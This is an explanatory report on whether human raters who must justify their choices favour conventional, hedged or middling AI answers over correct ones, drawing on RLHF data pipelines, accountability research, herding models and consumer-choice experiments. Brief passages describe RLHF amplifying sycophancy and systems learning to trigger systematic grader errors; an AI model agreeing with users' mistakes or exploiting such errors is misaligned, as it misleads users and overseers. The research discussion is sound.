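# Do raters who must justify their choices favour safe AI answers over correct ones?

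## The question and the terms it depends on

Companies train AI chat systems partly on human judgement. They pay people, called raters or annotators, to read two answers to the same question and mark the better one, then train the system to give answers like the preferred ones. Raters often have to write a short reason for each choice, which a reviewer may read. Psychologists have long suspected that people who expect to have to justify a choice pick whatever is easiest to defend, such as the middle option, the usual one, or the one that nobody gets blamed for. A rater who does this could teach an AI system to give safe answers when it had better ones available. Here, "safe" means safe for the rater who picks the answer, and does not refer to whether the content is dangerous.

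Suppose a user asks which planet is closest to Earth, averaged over time. The first answer is Venus, described as Earth's nearest neighbour. The second is Mercury, with the explanation that Venus comes closer than any other planet but spends much of its time on the far side of the Sun, while Mercury's small orbit never takes it so far away. Mercury is correct, with an average distance of about 1.04 times the distance from Earth to the Sun, against 1.14 for Venus. But most people would say Venus, and the rater has only a sentence or two to justify her choice to her reviewer. The reviewer will readily accept "Venus is our nearest neighbour", but may not believe the longer explanation that Mercury requires.

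### How a rating reaches the model

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rating job in detail. It covers more than 40,000 comparisons that over 6,400 raters made for the chipmaker NVIDIA. A rater reads a conversation and two alternative final answers from different AI models. She picks one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or declares that neither answer is valid. She cannot declare a tie. She then justifies her choice in 10 to 50 words. She may check facts with a search engine but may not ask a chatbot.

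Three to five raters do this independently for each pair. The researchers keep the three ratings that agree best, discard the pair if those three lie more than two points apart, and round their average to a whole number. For example, four raters might judge the planet pair on this scale, where negative numbers favour the first answer. Three prefer Venus, at −2, −2 and −1. The fourth knows some astronomy and gives Mercury +3. The filter drops the fourth rating, and the pair goes into the data as −2. With all four ratings, the average would have been −0.5, close to a draw. Dropping outliers is a sensible way to remove careless ratings, and most lone dissenters are probably wrong, but it also removes the ratings of the occasional dissenter who is right.

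Records of this kind are preference data. Developers use them to train a reward model, a second AI model that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, or score. Training adjusts the scores until the gap between two answers' scores matches how often raters prefer one to the other. Equal scores mean that raters are equally likely to choose either answer, and a wide gap means that nearly all of them choose the higher-scoring one. The developers then train the chat system itself to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The rater's written reason usually plays no part in it, so her choice has the same effect on training whatever her motive.

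Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the winning answer in a pair was only preferred to the alternative shown and need not be correct. Human comparisons are also only one source of preference data. Many teams use ratings from other AI models, and nobody outside the leading companies knows the mix behind their latest systems. In mathematics, developers can often build the pairs from automatic checks of correctness, so the habits of human raters should matter most for questions with no such check.

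### Why a steady habit is worse than random error

Most rater mistakes do little lasting harm, because adding raters makes random errors less likely to change the majority answer. If each rater picks the wrong answer 30% of the time, at random, a majority of five will be wrong about 16% of the time, and a majority of 101 almost never. But adding raters makes the result worse when most of them favour the same wrong answer. If 60% of raters choose the familiar answer on questions like the planet one because it is easy to defend, a majority of five will be wrong about 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

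Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) draw the same distinction in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, though their concern is that stressful working conditions may shift what raters reward. Errors that scatter around a stable preference average out as more labels are collected, but a persistent shift in one direction remains, even if every rater works alone. According to a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, an overseer can overcome noise by sampling more human answers, but can avoid a systematic error only by asking different questions.

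Raters who play safe can distort a reward model even when the correct answer still wins most of the ratings. If that answer would have taken 80% of the ratings but takes 65% because some raters play safe, the reward model learns a narrower gap. Across thousands of pairs, the model may also pick up on whatever the favoured answers have in common. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of length. Raters who cannot judge the content of an answer, or are too tired to, may favour the longer one, and the reward model can then reward length itself. It could learn to reward familiar-sounding answers in the same way.

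Training on the reward model can then enlarge the tilt. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens for sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with a user's mistaken belief. With light training, the system becomes more sycophantic if, among the answers it was already producing, the sycophantic ones score higher on average than the ones that correct the user. The size of the change also depends on how mixed the system's answers were at the start, because the formula multiplies the share of answers that have the trait by the share that lack it. For a system that says Venus half the time, that product is 0.25. For one that says Venus 95% of the time, it is under 0.05, so the same tilt in the scores changes its answers much less. Their mathematics covers any trait of an answer, so it also applies to conventional answers if the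 reward model favours them, which has to be established from evidence about raters.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to distrust a low error rate. The paper is about automatic checkers, but its reasoning also applies to raters. Random errors are equally likely on any answer throughout training, but systematic errors depend on what the answer contains, so a system can learn to write answers that trigger them. An error that was rare at the start can then become common.

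### Answering to someone, and having to give reasons

In this report, accountability is the expectation that one may have to explain or defend a judgement to others, who may approve, blame or sanction. The definition follows *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015), a review of research on accountability at work. It requires an audience whose opinion matters, a chance that this audience will evaluate the decision, a chance of having to give an account, and a reward or penalty that depends on the result. The person only has to expect that the evaluation might happen, so accountability is a state of mind, and two raters under identical rules can differ in it. For example, one may expect a strict reviewer to read every line, while the other may have concluded after a month that nobody reads anything.

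The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose work has shaped most of this research, told Beck (2017) that accountability refers to "who must answer to whom for what under what ground rules". A rater who answers to an astronomer and a rater who answers to a manager with a quota are both accountable, but there's no reason to expect them to behave the same way.

A justification requirement is a rule that a person must give reasons for a choice, whether or not anyone will judge those reasons. Raters can face this rule without being accountable, for example if a researcher collects their reasons to train another model and promises that no one will hold them against the raters. A rater can also be accountable without having to give written reasons, if she knows that her supervisor can look up any of her past choices and ask about it.

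The HelpSteer3 raters had to justify their choices. Some were probably also accountable for them, since one of the two firms that managed the raters has a procedure for appealing against bad reviews and disciplinary measures. Commercial rating work tends to combine justification and accountability, so they are easy to conflate, but they could have opposite effects. A rater who has to write down why Venus is closest may notice that she has no argument and switch to Mercury. A rater who is worried about the reviewer may instead drop a Mercury answer that she believes is correct. An experimenter who tells people they will have to justify their choices to others introduces both pressures at once, so the result alone can't show which one was responsible.

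### The middle option and the usual one

Research on defensible choices has mostly used consumer products, so a hotel booking can illustrate its terms. An office assistant is booking a hotel for a visiting colleague. One hotel costs £80 and is 40 minutes' walk from the office, and another costs £120 and is 20 minutes away. Adding a third hotel, at £160 and five minutes away, makes the £120 hotel the compromise option, because it is now neither the best nor the worst on price or distance. If 40 in 100 assistants would book it when there are two hotels, and 50 would when there are three, the increase of ten is the compromise effect.

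If a £130 hotel 25 minutes away replaces the £160 one, nobody should choose it, because the £120 hotel is both cheaper and nearer. It is not clearly worse than the £80 hotel, which is cheaper but farther away. If more people choose the £120 hotel after the change, that increase is the attraction effect. The £120 hotel has become easier to justify because it now beats another option on both price and distance.

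The conventional option is the one most people would pick, or the one that fits the prevailing norm. Here it may be the £80 hotel, because the firm has always put its visitors there. That hotel is at one end of the range on both price and distance, so it is not the compromise option. An assistant who wants to avoid blame could justify choosing either option.

This research is hard to apply directly to raters who compare two AI answers, because the compromise and attraction effects both need at least three options. With only two answers, neither is the middle one. An answer can still recommend a middle position between the views people hold on the subject, but the assumption that raters favour a middle opinion the way people favour a middle hotel needs testing.

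### Hedged, consensus-sounding, middling

Complaints about bland AI answers tend to treat three properties as one. An answer may hedge, meaning its wording signals uncertainty or avoids commitment ("it may be", "experts differ"). It may sound like the consensus. Or it may take a middle position between others. An answer can have one of these properties without the other two. For example, someone might ask an AI system what a council should do about a town's 50 km/h speed limit when some campaigners want 30 and most residents want no change. "Keep it at 50, as most people here want" sounds like the consensus, but it doesn't hedge, and it is at one end of the range. "Cut it to 40" takes a middle position without hedging, and that position may have no supporters. "A limit of 30 might prevent some serious injuries, though the effect could be small" hedges but leans towards the unpopular end.

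So evidence about one property can't replace evidence about another. Even if shoppers like the middle hotel, raters may not like the word "might". Raters who dislike "might" could still prefer the familiar answer, perhaps even more when it comes without qualifications. The Venus answer, for example, is conventional and wrong, and is stated with complete certainty.

Raters can also hedge in their own ratings, which is different from preferring cautious answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, left the tie option out of an earlier version of the same rating scale to discourage raters from avoiding a choice. A rater who marks one answer in every pair as only "slightly better" is hedging, but she may still prefer the bolder answer each time.

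A hedge can make an answer true. The HelpSteer3 guidelines include a sample question about how many times Spain has won the European football championship. An AI system whose training data ends before July 2024 will say three, but Spain won a fourth that month. The guidelines tell raters to mark down "three times" as outdated but to accept "as of July 2021, three times", which is still true because it gives a date.

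### When the safe choice is a mistake

The conventional answer is usually right, because most people know things like which country Paris is in. A rater who knows nothing about a question will therefore usually do well to choose what everybody else would say. If the familiar answer is correct in 95 pairs out of 100, a rater who always picks it is wrong in only five, and on the other 95 her choices match those of a rater who checks every fact. The two raters differ only on pairs where the familiar answer is wrong, such as Venus and Mercury, so a test of the habit needs enough of those pairs, with the right answer known in advance.

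Even then, a wrong choice has more than one explanation. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists common misconceptions among the causes of bad ratings. Plenty of raters would pick Venus because they believe it is correct, and removing the reviewer would not change that. The rater who matters for the theory suspects that Mercury is right, or would have found out with a minute's searching, but chooses Venus because she may have to defend herself. Both choices look the same in the preference data, so they affect the reward model in the same way. Developers would need to give the first kind of rater better facts, but for the second they would need to change who she answers to and how.

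The evidence therefore has to show whether raters pick a hedged, conventional or middling answer over a correct one more often when they expect to justify their choices than when they don't.

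## Theory: why an accountable rater might pass over the better answer

A rater might have several motives for choosing an answer she believes is worse. Psychologists and economists proposed these motives in work on shoppers, students and fund managers, long before anyone paid people to compare AI answers. Some of this work predicts that a rater who expects to justify her choice will favour the safe answer, while other work predicts that she will think harder and choose better.

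### Choosing the option with the best reasons

Reason-based choice is the theory that people who are unsure of their preferences pick the option they can best support with reasons. Eldar Shafir, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky reviewed the evidence for it in *Reason-based choice* (1993). They argue that people facing a hard choice look for reasons, or construct them, to resolve the conflict between the options and to justify their choice to themselves and others.

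Four years earlier, Simonson (1989) had worked out in *Choice Based on Reasons* what this implies for someone whose choice others will judge. The office assistant booking a hotel knows every price and walking time, but may not know whether saving 20 minutes is worth £40, in which case neither hotel is clearly better. Adding the £130 hotel can break the tie by giving her a reason to book the £120 one, which is clearly better than the £130 one.

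She probably knows even less about the tastes of the manager who will see the bill. "It was worth £40 to save 20 minutes" will persuade him only if he agrees about the value of time, but "It was cheaper and nearer than this other one" is true whatever he thinks. Simonson therefore expects people who face evaluation to prefer reasons that are "robust over differences in weights and values", and thinks plain statements of fact are the most robust. Evaluators also often judge a decision without hearing the reasons for it, which favours options that look sensible at a glance.

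The middle option is safe in another way. A manager who cares only about price would have wanted the £80 hotel, and one who cares only about distance would have wanted the £160 one. The £120 hotel is at most £40 away from what he wanted, while either of the others could be £80 away. But the middle hotel is neither the cheapest nor the closest, so it can be harder to defend. Simonson predicts that its safety will outweigh this difficulty overall when the evaluator's preferences are unknown.

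In theory, a rater who must justify her choice will sometimes prefer the less familiar answer. If she has looked up the average distances of Mercury and Venus from Earth, she has an excellent reason to choose Mercury, because those distances don't depend on the reviewer's tastes. She is more likely to choose the conventional answer, Venus, when she suspects that Mercury is right but can't show it in 50 words, or when she expects the reviewer to glance at her choice and skip her explanation.

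The theory can also be made to fit almost any choice, since people can usually find a reason for what they chose. Simonson gives the example of someone who buys a loaf because it tastes good. We could say that she prefers tasty bread or that tasty bread is easier to justify, but the second explanation adds nothing to the first. Similarly, if a rater picks Mercury "because it's correct", we could say that she prefers correct answers or that they are easier to justify. To test the theory, a researcher has to find a case where the easiest choice to defend differs from the one the person would otherwise make, and say in advance which is which.

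### Coping with an audience

Tetlock's account of accountability compares people making decisions, somewhat loosely, to politicians. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, which summarises his 1985 chapter on the theory, people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to, and prefer to do so with little effort. How they do this depends on what they know about the audience and whether they have already committed themselves. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) describes three ways of coping and tests them in an experiment.

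People who know the audience's view, and have not yet taken a position, tend to adopt that view. Tetlock calls this the acceptability heuristic. A rater who has learned that her reviewer likes short, familiar answers can mark those as better to avoid the work of checking. She may do this automatically, or she may imagine how the reviewer thinks and end up partly persuaded. Tetlock told Beck that some people deliberately shift their views towards an audience's and then "snap back" when the audience disappears. Even if the rater does this, the reward model is still trained on the rating she gave with the reviewer in mind.

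If people don't know the audience's view, they can't simply copy it. Tetlock and colleagues expect them to criticise their own view in advance by imagining possible objections. A rater might ask herself what she would say to a reviewer who knew some astronomy, then look up the distances and switch from Venus to Mercury. Here accountability produces the better rating. Tetlock and colleagues also allow for a lazier response, in which people move towards the middle of the scale to avoid disagreeing sharply with anyone. A rater who did this would mark many answers as only "slightly better".

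Once people have committed themselves to a position, they spend most of their effort defending it, which is called defensive bolstering. HelpSteer3 raters may do this because they chose a grade before writing a justification. A rater who has already marked Venus as better may use her 50 words to defend that grade. She knew before she read the answers that she would have to justify her grade, so she may have examined her view earlier, but the writing itself could come too late to change it.

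People can also combine these responses. Someone who is unsure what the audience thinks might guess, move some way towards that view, and think through the objections as well. Tetlock and colleagues expect this to produce a complicated position somewhere in the middle.

A rater's situation may also change over time. On her first day she has little idea what her reviewer wants, so the theory predicts that she will examine her own judgements. After a few months of corrections she probably has a good idea, and can give it to him without much thought. This does no harm if he wants well-sourced answers even when they are surprising, but if he tends to reject anything unfamiliar, she will learn to do the same. Tetlock's 1985 chapter recommends research on a form of structured debate in which leaders keep their views to themselves, and a rating firm could similarly keep reviewers from revealing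 which answers they favour. But Tetlock told Beck that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" of accountability make people more self-critical.

### Being wrong in company

Economists have a separate explanation that does not require the rater to be lazy or confused. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who care about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. This reputational herding wastes information but can be rational for the manager.

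Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, explain the model using two managers who consider the same investment, one after the other. Neither the managers nor their employer know whether each manager is able. Able managers all receive the same useful information, while the others receive noise. If both managers make the same mistake, the employer may conclude that they were able but unlucky, since able managers act on the same information. If the second manager decides differently from the first and is wrong, she looks incompetent.

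An example shows how strong the pull can be. Suppose that half of all managers are able and have information that is right 90% of the time, while the others are right half the time. The investment is equally likely to succeed or fail. The employer assumes that each manager acted on her own information, and he starts with a 50% belief that the second manager is able. That belief rises to 66% if both managers are right and to 60% if only the second is right. It falls to 33% if both are wrong and to 7% if only the second is wrong. On these figures, the second manager should depart from the first only if she is at least 69% sure of her own view. If she is 60% sure, she copies the first manager's decision even though she thinks it is probably wrong.

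Scharfstein and Stein believed that herding required able managers to have correlated information. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on their article, showed that in the simplest, symmetric version of the model this holds only when success and failure are equally likely at the start. When the odds already favour the first manager's choice, the second may copy it even if their information is independent. In the symmetric version, though, someone who cared only about choosing well would copy it too. If the managers' information can also be inconclusive, she may copy a decision that she thinks is probably wrong.

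Unlike fund managers, raters usually can't see what the others chose, so they have to guess, and the conventional answer is the obvious guess. A rater may also pick it for honest reasons. If she thinks most people have heard something about the planets that she has missed, following them is a sensible use of evidence. Bikhchandani and Sharma treat this as a separate, information-based kind of herding, and warn that the motives are hard to tell apart in records of trades. They also describe managers who stay close to a benchmark because their pay falls when they do worse than it. Raters whose bonus depended on agreeing with their colleagues would have a similar incentive.

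In the model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, decision makers with a high reputation herd less because they trust their own information more and can better survive a bad outcome, although earlier research had predicted otherwise. Herding increases when experts' information is highly correlated. By this reasoning, new raters should choose the safe answer more often than raters with a long record of good reviews, and raters who all rely on the same search results should herd more. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2001), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, point out that concern for reputation can push some managers away from the herd, so a rater who wants to stand out as unusually sharp has a reason to pick Mercury.

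### How unequal the blame has to be

A short calculation with invented figures shows when fear of blame will change a rater's choice. A user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton tablecloth. One answer gives the conventional advice, which is to use salt, and the other says to pour boiling water through the stain. The rater thinks the salt answer is 60% likely to be right and the boiling-water answer 80%. (These add up to more than 100% because both methods might work.) If she picks salt and it doesn't work, the reviewer will hardly mind, and she gets 1 unit of blame. If she picks boiling water and it doesn't work, he will question her judgement, and she gets 3.

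Her expected blame for choosing an answer is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the blame she would get if it were. For salt this is 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, and for boiling water it is 0.2 × 3 = 0.60. If she only wants to avoid blame, she picks salt, although she thinks it is twice as likely to be wrong. She would pick boiling water only if she were more than about 87% sure of it, because its expected blame would then be below 0.40. If both answers carried the same blame of 1, the expected blame for boiling water would be 0.20 and she would choose it.

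The threshold depends on the ratio between the two kinds of blame and on whether both answers could be right, as with the stain, or only one, as with the planets. If only one can be right, the rater's probabilities for the two answers must add up to 100%, so being more sure of the unusual answer makes her less sure of the conventional one, and the threshold is lower.

| Blame for a wrong unusual answer, if blame for a wrong conventional answer is 1 | How sure she must be of the unusual answer if the conventional one is 60% likely and both may be right | How sure she must be if exactly one is right |
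|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 67% |
| 3 | 87% | 75% |
| 5 | 92% | 83% |
| 10 | 96% | 91% |

The argument depends most on the assumption that raters are blamed more for choosing a wrong unusual answer than a wrong conventional one. A ratio of three is plausible, but nobody has measured it for raters. In the herding example, the second manager's standing falls by 17 points if she is wrong in company and 43 if she is wrong alone, a ratio of about 2.6. A fair reviewer could also produce unequal blame. If he checks unusual answers more often than conventional ones, he might catch 90% of the wrong unusual answers and 30% of the wrong conventional ones. Even if he blamed the rater equally for every error he caught, the rater could expect three times as much blame for choosing a wrong unusual answer. Checking both kinds equally often would remove this difference.

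The calculation also leaves out the praise she might get from the reviewer for choosing an unusual answer that turns out to be right. She thinks boiling water is 80% likely to be right, so praise worth only 0.25 units would make up the difference, and anything more would make it the better choice for her.

The model also leaves out conscience. Most raters presumably dislike giving a wrong rating even if nobody finds out. If the rater feels a private loss of 1 unit whenever she is wrong, whichever answer she chose, the totals become 0.80 for both answers and she is indifferent. If the reviewer reads only one rating in ten, expected blame falls to a tenth, and a private loss of just over 0.1 is enough to make her choose the answer she believes in. So the theory predicts the most defensive choices where reviewers check nearly everything, punish unusual mistakes harshly and give little credit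 for unusual successes.

### From the ratings to the model's answers

In the blame calculation, every rater with those beliefs and penalties would choose salt. Real raters have different beliefs and reviewers, so suppose, again for illustration, that they pick the conventional answer in 75% of such pairs.

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which puts the probability that raters prefer the higher-scoring answer at 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the difference between the two answers' scores. Fitting the model brings these probabilities as close as possible to the raters' choices (*The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025). To predict a 75% preference for the conventional answer, the model must score it higher by ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10 points.

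*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the ideal result of training the chat system on these scores. Each answer's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original behaviour, so a smaller β lets the system move farther. (Shapira and colleagues write the formula with β multiplying the reward, so in their paper a larger β means stronger training.)

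Suppose a system starts out giving each answer half the time, and the reward is 0 for the unusual answer and 1.10 for the conventional one. With β = 1, the weights are 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for the conventional answer and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the unusual one, so the system gives the conventional answer 75% of the time, as often as the raters chose it. With β = 0.5, the reward counts double, the conventional answer's weight becomes 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, and the system gives that answer 90% of the time, more often than the raters chose it. If the raters had picked the conventional answer in only 25% of pairs, the same training would have reduced its share to 25% with β = 1 and 10% with β = 0.5.

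The result also depends on how often the system initially gave the conventional answer. If it did so only 10% of the time, that share would rise to 25% with β = 1 and to 50% with β = 0.5.

Developers can also use a reward model without retraining the system, by having the system write several answers and keeping the one that scores highest. Shapira and colleagues analyse this method, called best-of-N, and show that its effect depends on how answers rank. In the two-answer example, the system gives the unusual answer only if every draw produces it. With four draws from a system that writes each answer half the time, that happens about 6% of the time, so users get the conventional answer about 94% of the time. The result would be the same if only 51% of raters had preferred the conventional answer, because any lead ranks it first.

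These results assume that training reaches the ideal balance between reward and penalty. Developers may stop earlier, which would make the shift smaller. The formula also treats 75% as a single preference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes raters as each having their own unobserved scoring of the answers, and very different groups can produce the same percentage. The reward model learns the same lead whether three quarters of the raters always choose the safe answer and the rest never do, or every rater chooses it three times in four.

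Averaging can also hide the effect of accountability. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk model ratings as a mixture of what a rater would choose in different states of mind, and the same mathematics applies to a rater who is only sometimes under review. Suppose she picks the conventional answer 90% of the time when she expects a check and 20% of the time when she doesn't. If she expects a check on half of her work, she picks the conventional answer 55% of the time overall. The reward model then gives that answer a small lead of 0.20, although she strongly preferred the other one when she didn't expect a check.

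Another assumption is that all unusual answers get the same score. Shapira and colleagues show that a few answers with very high scores can reverse the direction of change when training is strong. Suppose that 95% of the system's unusual answers score 0 and the other 5% score 4, high enough that about 95% of raters would prefer them to the conventional answer. If the system starts with 50% conventional answers, training with a strong penalty (β = 2) raises that share to 57%, but training with a weaker penalty (β = 1) lowers it to 45%. So unusual answers could survive training if a small part of them were good enough that most raters preferred them.

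The example also assumes that the reward model can recognise a conventional answer to a question it has not seen before. If it learned only that raters prefer salt for wine stains, that preference would not affect its scores on other questions. Researchers would need to measure whether real reward models favour conventional answers in general. Finally, developers may combine the raters' scores with other signals. If a separate fact check added more than 1.10 points to a correct unusual answer and nothing to a wrong conventional one, training would favour the correct answer even though most raters had passed over it.

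## Choice experiments: the middle option and the clearly better option

Simonson tested his predictions on students in 1989, in a pilot and three further studies. In the largest one, a student might choose among three $12 calculators that differed only in their number of functions and their chance of needing repair within two years. One had 16 functions and a 3% chance of repair, another had 24 functions and a 5% chance, and the last had 32 functions and a 7% chance. No calculator was better than another on both measures, and the 24-function one was the compromise option. It got 45% of the choices, against 26% for the 16-function calculator and 29% for the 32-function one.

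To test whether students simply liked having 24 functions, Simonson gave other students a set that started lower or higher on the same scale. The 16-function calculator's share rose from 26% to 48% when it was between calculators with 8 and 24 functions. The 32-function calculator's share rose from 29% to 40% when it was between those with 24 and 40. But the 24-function calculator had a 47% share in one of the sets where it was at an end, so being in the middle may not have helped it much. Moving the set also changes the alternatives, and the 16-function calculator may have gained partly because the 8-function one was a weak alternative.

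A test with calculator batteries avoids this problem. Every student chose between a battery that lasted 12 hours and had a 2% chance of corroding and one that lasted 14 hours and had a 4% chance. Some students also read about an unavailable 10-hour battery that never corroded, which put the 12-hour battery in the middle. Others read about an unavailable 16-hour battery with a 6% chance of corroding, which put the 14-hour battery in the middle. In the first group, 66% chose the 12-hour battery, compared with 40% in the second.

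### In confidence or in front of the class

Simonson randomly assigned the students to two groups to test whether an audience strengthens these effects. He promised one group complete confidentiality and told them to leave their names off the form. The other group printed their names and initialled every page. They read that a booklet would list everyone's choices by surname, that the class would evaluate those choices, and that they might have to justify them. This comparison mainly tests accountability, but it also includes a possible requirement to justify choices.

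As predicted, the pilot on 147 marketing students showed both the compromise effect and the attraction effect in students' confidence, and both effects were stronger among students who expected the class to evaluate them.

The main study had 372 students from three universities. An option's share was on average 17.5 points higher when it was in the middle, and the gain was statistically significant in nine of 11 cases. Expecting to be evaluated in front of the class increased this gain by only 2.6 points on average. That increase depends on two mouthwashes, whose gains were 24 and 15 points larger when students expected evaluation. The gain was no different for the batteries and seven points smaller for the two televisions. Without the mouthwashes, the average effect of expecting evaluation is slightly below zero.

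Simonson also fitted a model that gives each option a score and makes its share proportional to e raised to that score. The table shows how much an option's score rose when it was in the middle or clearly better than another option, with standard errors in brackets. The last three rows convert the scores into shares for a case where the options would otherwise be equally popular and nobody picks the clearly worse one.

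| | Middle option | Clearly better option |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in score, in confidence | 0.63 (0.08) | 1.17 (0.13) |
| Extra rise when expecting evaluation | 0.05 (0.11) | 0.44 (0.19) |
| Share if position made no difference | 33% | 50% |
| Share in confidence | 48% | 76% |
| Share when expecting evaluation | 50% | 83% |

The extra rise for the middle option is less than half its standard error. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.27, which would put the middle option's share in front of the class between 44% and 55%. Based on this study, a large effect of accountability is unlikely, but a gain of several points is still possible.

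The extra rise for the clearly better option is more than twice its standard error. Simonson's model treated each student's several choices as separate observations, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater. In the beer choice, one six-pack cost $1.90 and had a quality rating of 65, and the other cost $2.80 and had a rating of 75. When Simonson added a $3.10 beer that was no better than the $2.80 one, 67% of the students chose the $2.80 beer in confidence and 87% did so in front of the class. When he added a beer that made the $1.90 one look good, 42% chose the $1.90 beer in confidence and 44% did so in front of the class. Simonson suggests that students expected their classmates to think better of someone who bought good beer. If so, they were guessing at the audience's taste as well as looking for a reason that would satisfy anybody.

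### What the result from one university is worth

Simonson's main explanation for the weak result on the middle option was that many students didn't take the warning seriously. Afterwards he asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely they had thought it was that they would have to justify their choices to the class. Those he had warned averaged only 4.20, against 2.19 for those he had promised confidentiality. The gap was somewhat larger at his own university and only marginally significant at the other two. When he analysed his own university separately, expecting evaluation did strengthen the compromise effect, and the result was significant at the 1% level.

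This fits the theory, since an audience should only matter to people who believe they have one, and it agrees with the pilot. But he looked at the subgroup only after the whole sample had failed to show an effect, and with three universities there are several ways to divide the students, which makes it easier to find one that shows the effect. Also, if his own university supplied a third of the students, a result that significant would need an extra rise of roughly 0.45 there. For the overall figure to be 0.05, the other two would have had to average about −0.15, meaning that accountability slightly weakened the compromise effect for most of the sample.

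The weak warning also can't be the whole explanation, because it increased the attraction effect in the same students. The subgroup result is a good reason to repeat the experiment with a warning that everyone believes, but on its own it is weak evidence that accountable people choose the middle option.

### Less criticism, but no better defence

Simonson's next study suggests another reason for the weak result. He asked 100 psychology students to rate how likely a marketing class was to criticise someone who chose each option, and how difficult the choice would be to justify. To separate the effect of an option's position from its own merits, he also had the students judge the options in pairs, without the one that had put another in the middle or made it look clearly better.

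The students expected less criticism for choosing an option that clearly beat another, and they thought that choice would be easier to justify. They also expected less criticism for choosing the middle option, but they didn't think it would be easier to justify. When Simonson asked whom they would be more likely to criticise, 65 chose a student who tends to avoid the middle and 35 chose one who tends to pick it. They described people who pick the middle as "wishy washy", "too concerned about pleasing" and "settling for mediocrity".

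So the middle option is a good choice for someone who wants to avoid notice but a poor one for someone who has to argue for their choice. Simonson's warning led students to expect both being noticed and having to argue for their choice, and the effects may have partly cancelled out. Later experiments examined this by separating the two. A rater who writes a reason for every choice has to argue for it, but if she thinks nobody reads her reasons and her reviewer only looks for choices that seem odd, she is closer to someone who wants to avoid notice.

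In the last study, 23 graduate students thought aloud while they chose, and Simonson dropped two who kept falling silent. Students who picked the middle option usually gave its position as their reason, saying things such as "I'll take the middle alternative". They also talked for longer and more often called the decision difficult. Extra thought did not always bring students' choices into line with their stated priorities. When choosing a supermarket, one student rated the importance of distance 10 out of 10 and variety only 4. The student first chose the nearest shop, but switched to a more distant one after noticing that it was closer and better stocked than a third. Simonson concluded that accountable people may think more thoroughly without deciding better, which directly challenges the hopeful side of Tetlock's theory.

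### Whether the attraction effect survives real products

Simonson's options were rows of numbers, and he asked later researchers to try more natural ones. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, reported 38 studies of the attraction effect, most with more realistic options. They found the effect in four studies out of five when they described everything in numbers, and in two out of five when they added pictures or words to the numbers. They never found it in the other 27, most of which used things people could see, taste or touch.

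In one of these experiments, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid. Adding a half-strength grape drink should have made the normal grape drink more appealing, but the normal drink's share fell from 53% to 39%, a drop just short of statistical significance. In another, people chose between televisions. When picture quality was given as a number, adding a poor television raised the share of the similar but better one from 33% to 57%. When a photograph showed the quality instead, adding the poor television lowered that share from 53% to 35%. A repeat with about 4,000 web users did not find this drop, but it again found an attraction effect with numbers and none with photographs.

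Of Frederick and colleagues' tests, the one with restaurants is the most useful for AI answers, which are mostly prose. An earlier researcher had described restaurants in short phrases about food and atmosphere, and reported that adding a clearly worse restaurant raised the share of people choosing a similar but better one from 38% to 61%. Frederick and colleagues repeated this with twice as many people, and the share went from 47% to 49%. They did find the effect with products that had both quality scores and verbal descriptions, but it disappeared when they removed the scores.

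Other researchers have since found the effect without numerals. In *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023) showed people photographs of olive oil bottles and told them that bigger bottles cost more. When the choice was between a full big bottle and a full small one, 42.5% chose the big one. When a partly full big bottle stood between the two, 69.9% chose the full big one. The researchers think the effect depends on the kind of attribute. People can see that one bottle holds twice as much as another, but they can't compare colours in this way. When the options differed in qualities such as colour, adding a worse option of the same kind made people less likely to choose the better one.

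That distinction would explain the Kool-Aid result, since grape and cherry flavours can't be ranked by amount. It doesn't explain all of the earlier failures, though. In gambles, Frederick and colleagues found the effect when they gave the chance of winning as a percentage but not when they showed it as the shaded part of a wheel, which is a visible quantity. This doesn't contradict Brendl and colleagues, who don't claim that a visible quantity is always enough to produce the effect.

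The largest recent test is *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data, so they couldn't drop a disappointing result. Nearly 2,300 people took part, most of them choosing from sets of three consumer goods. The researchers tested 24 combinations of format (tables of numbers or bar charts), layout (two versions) and order of the options (six versions), and found the attraction effect in 23. On average, people chose the clearly better option about one and a half times as often as its rival.

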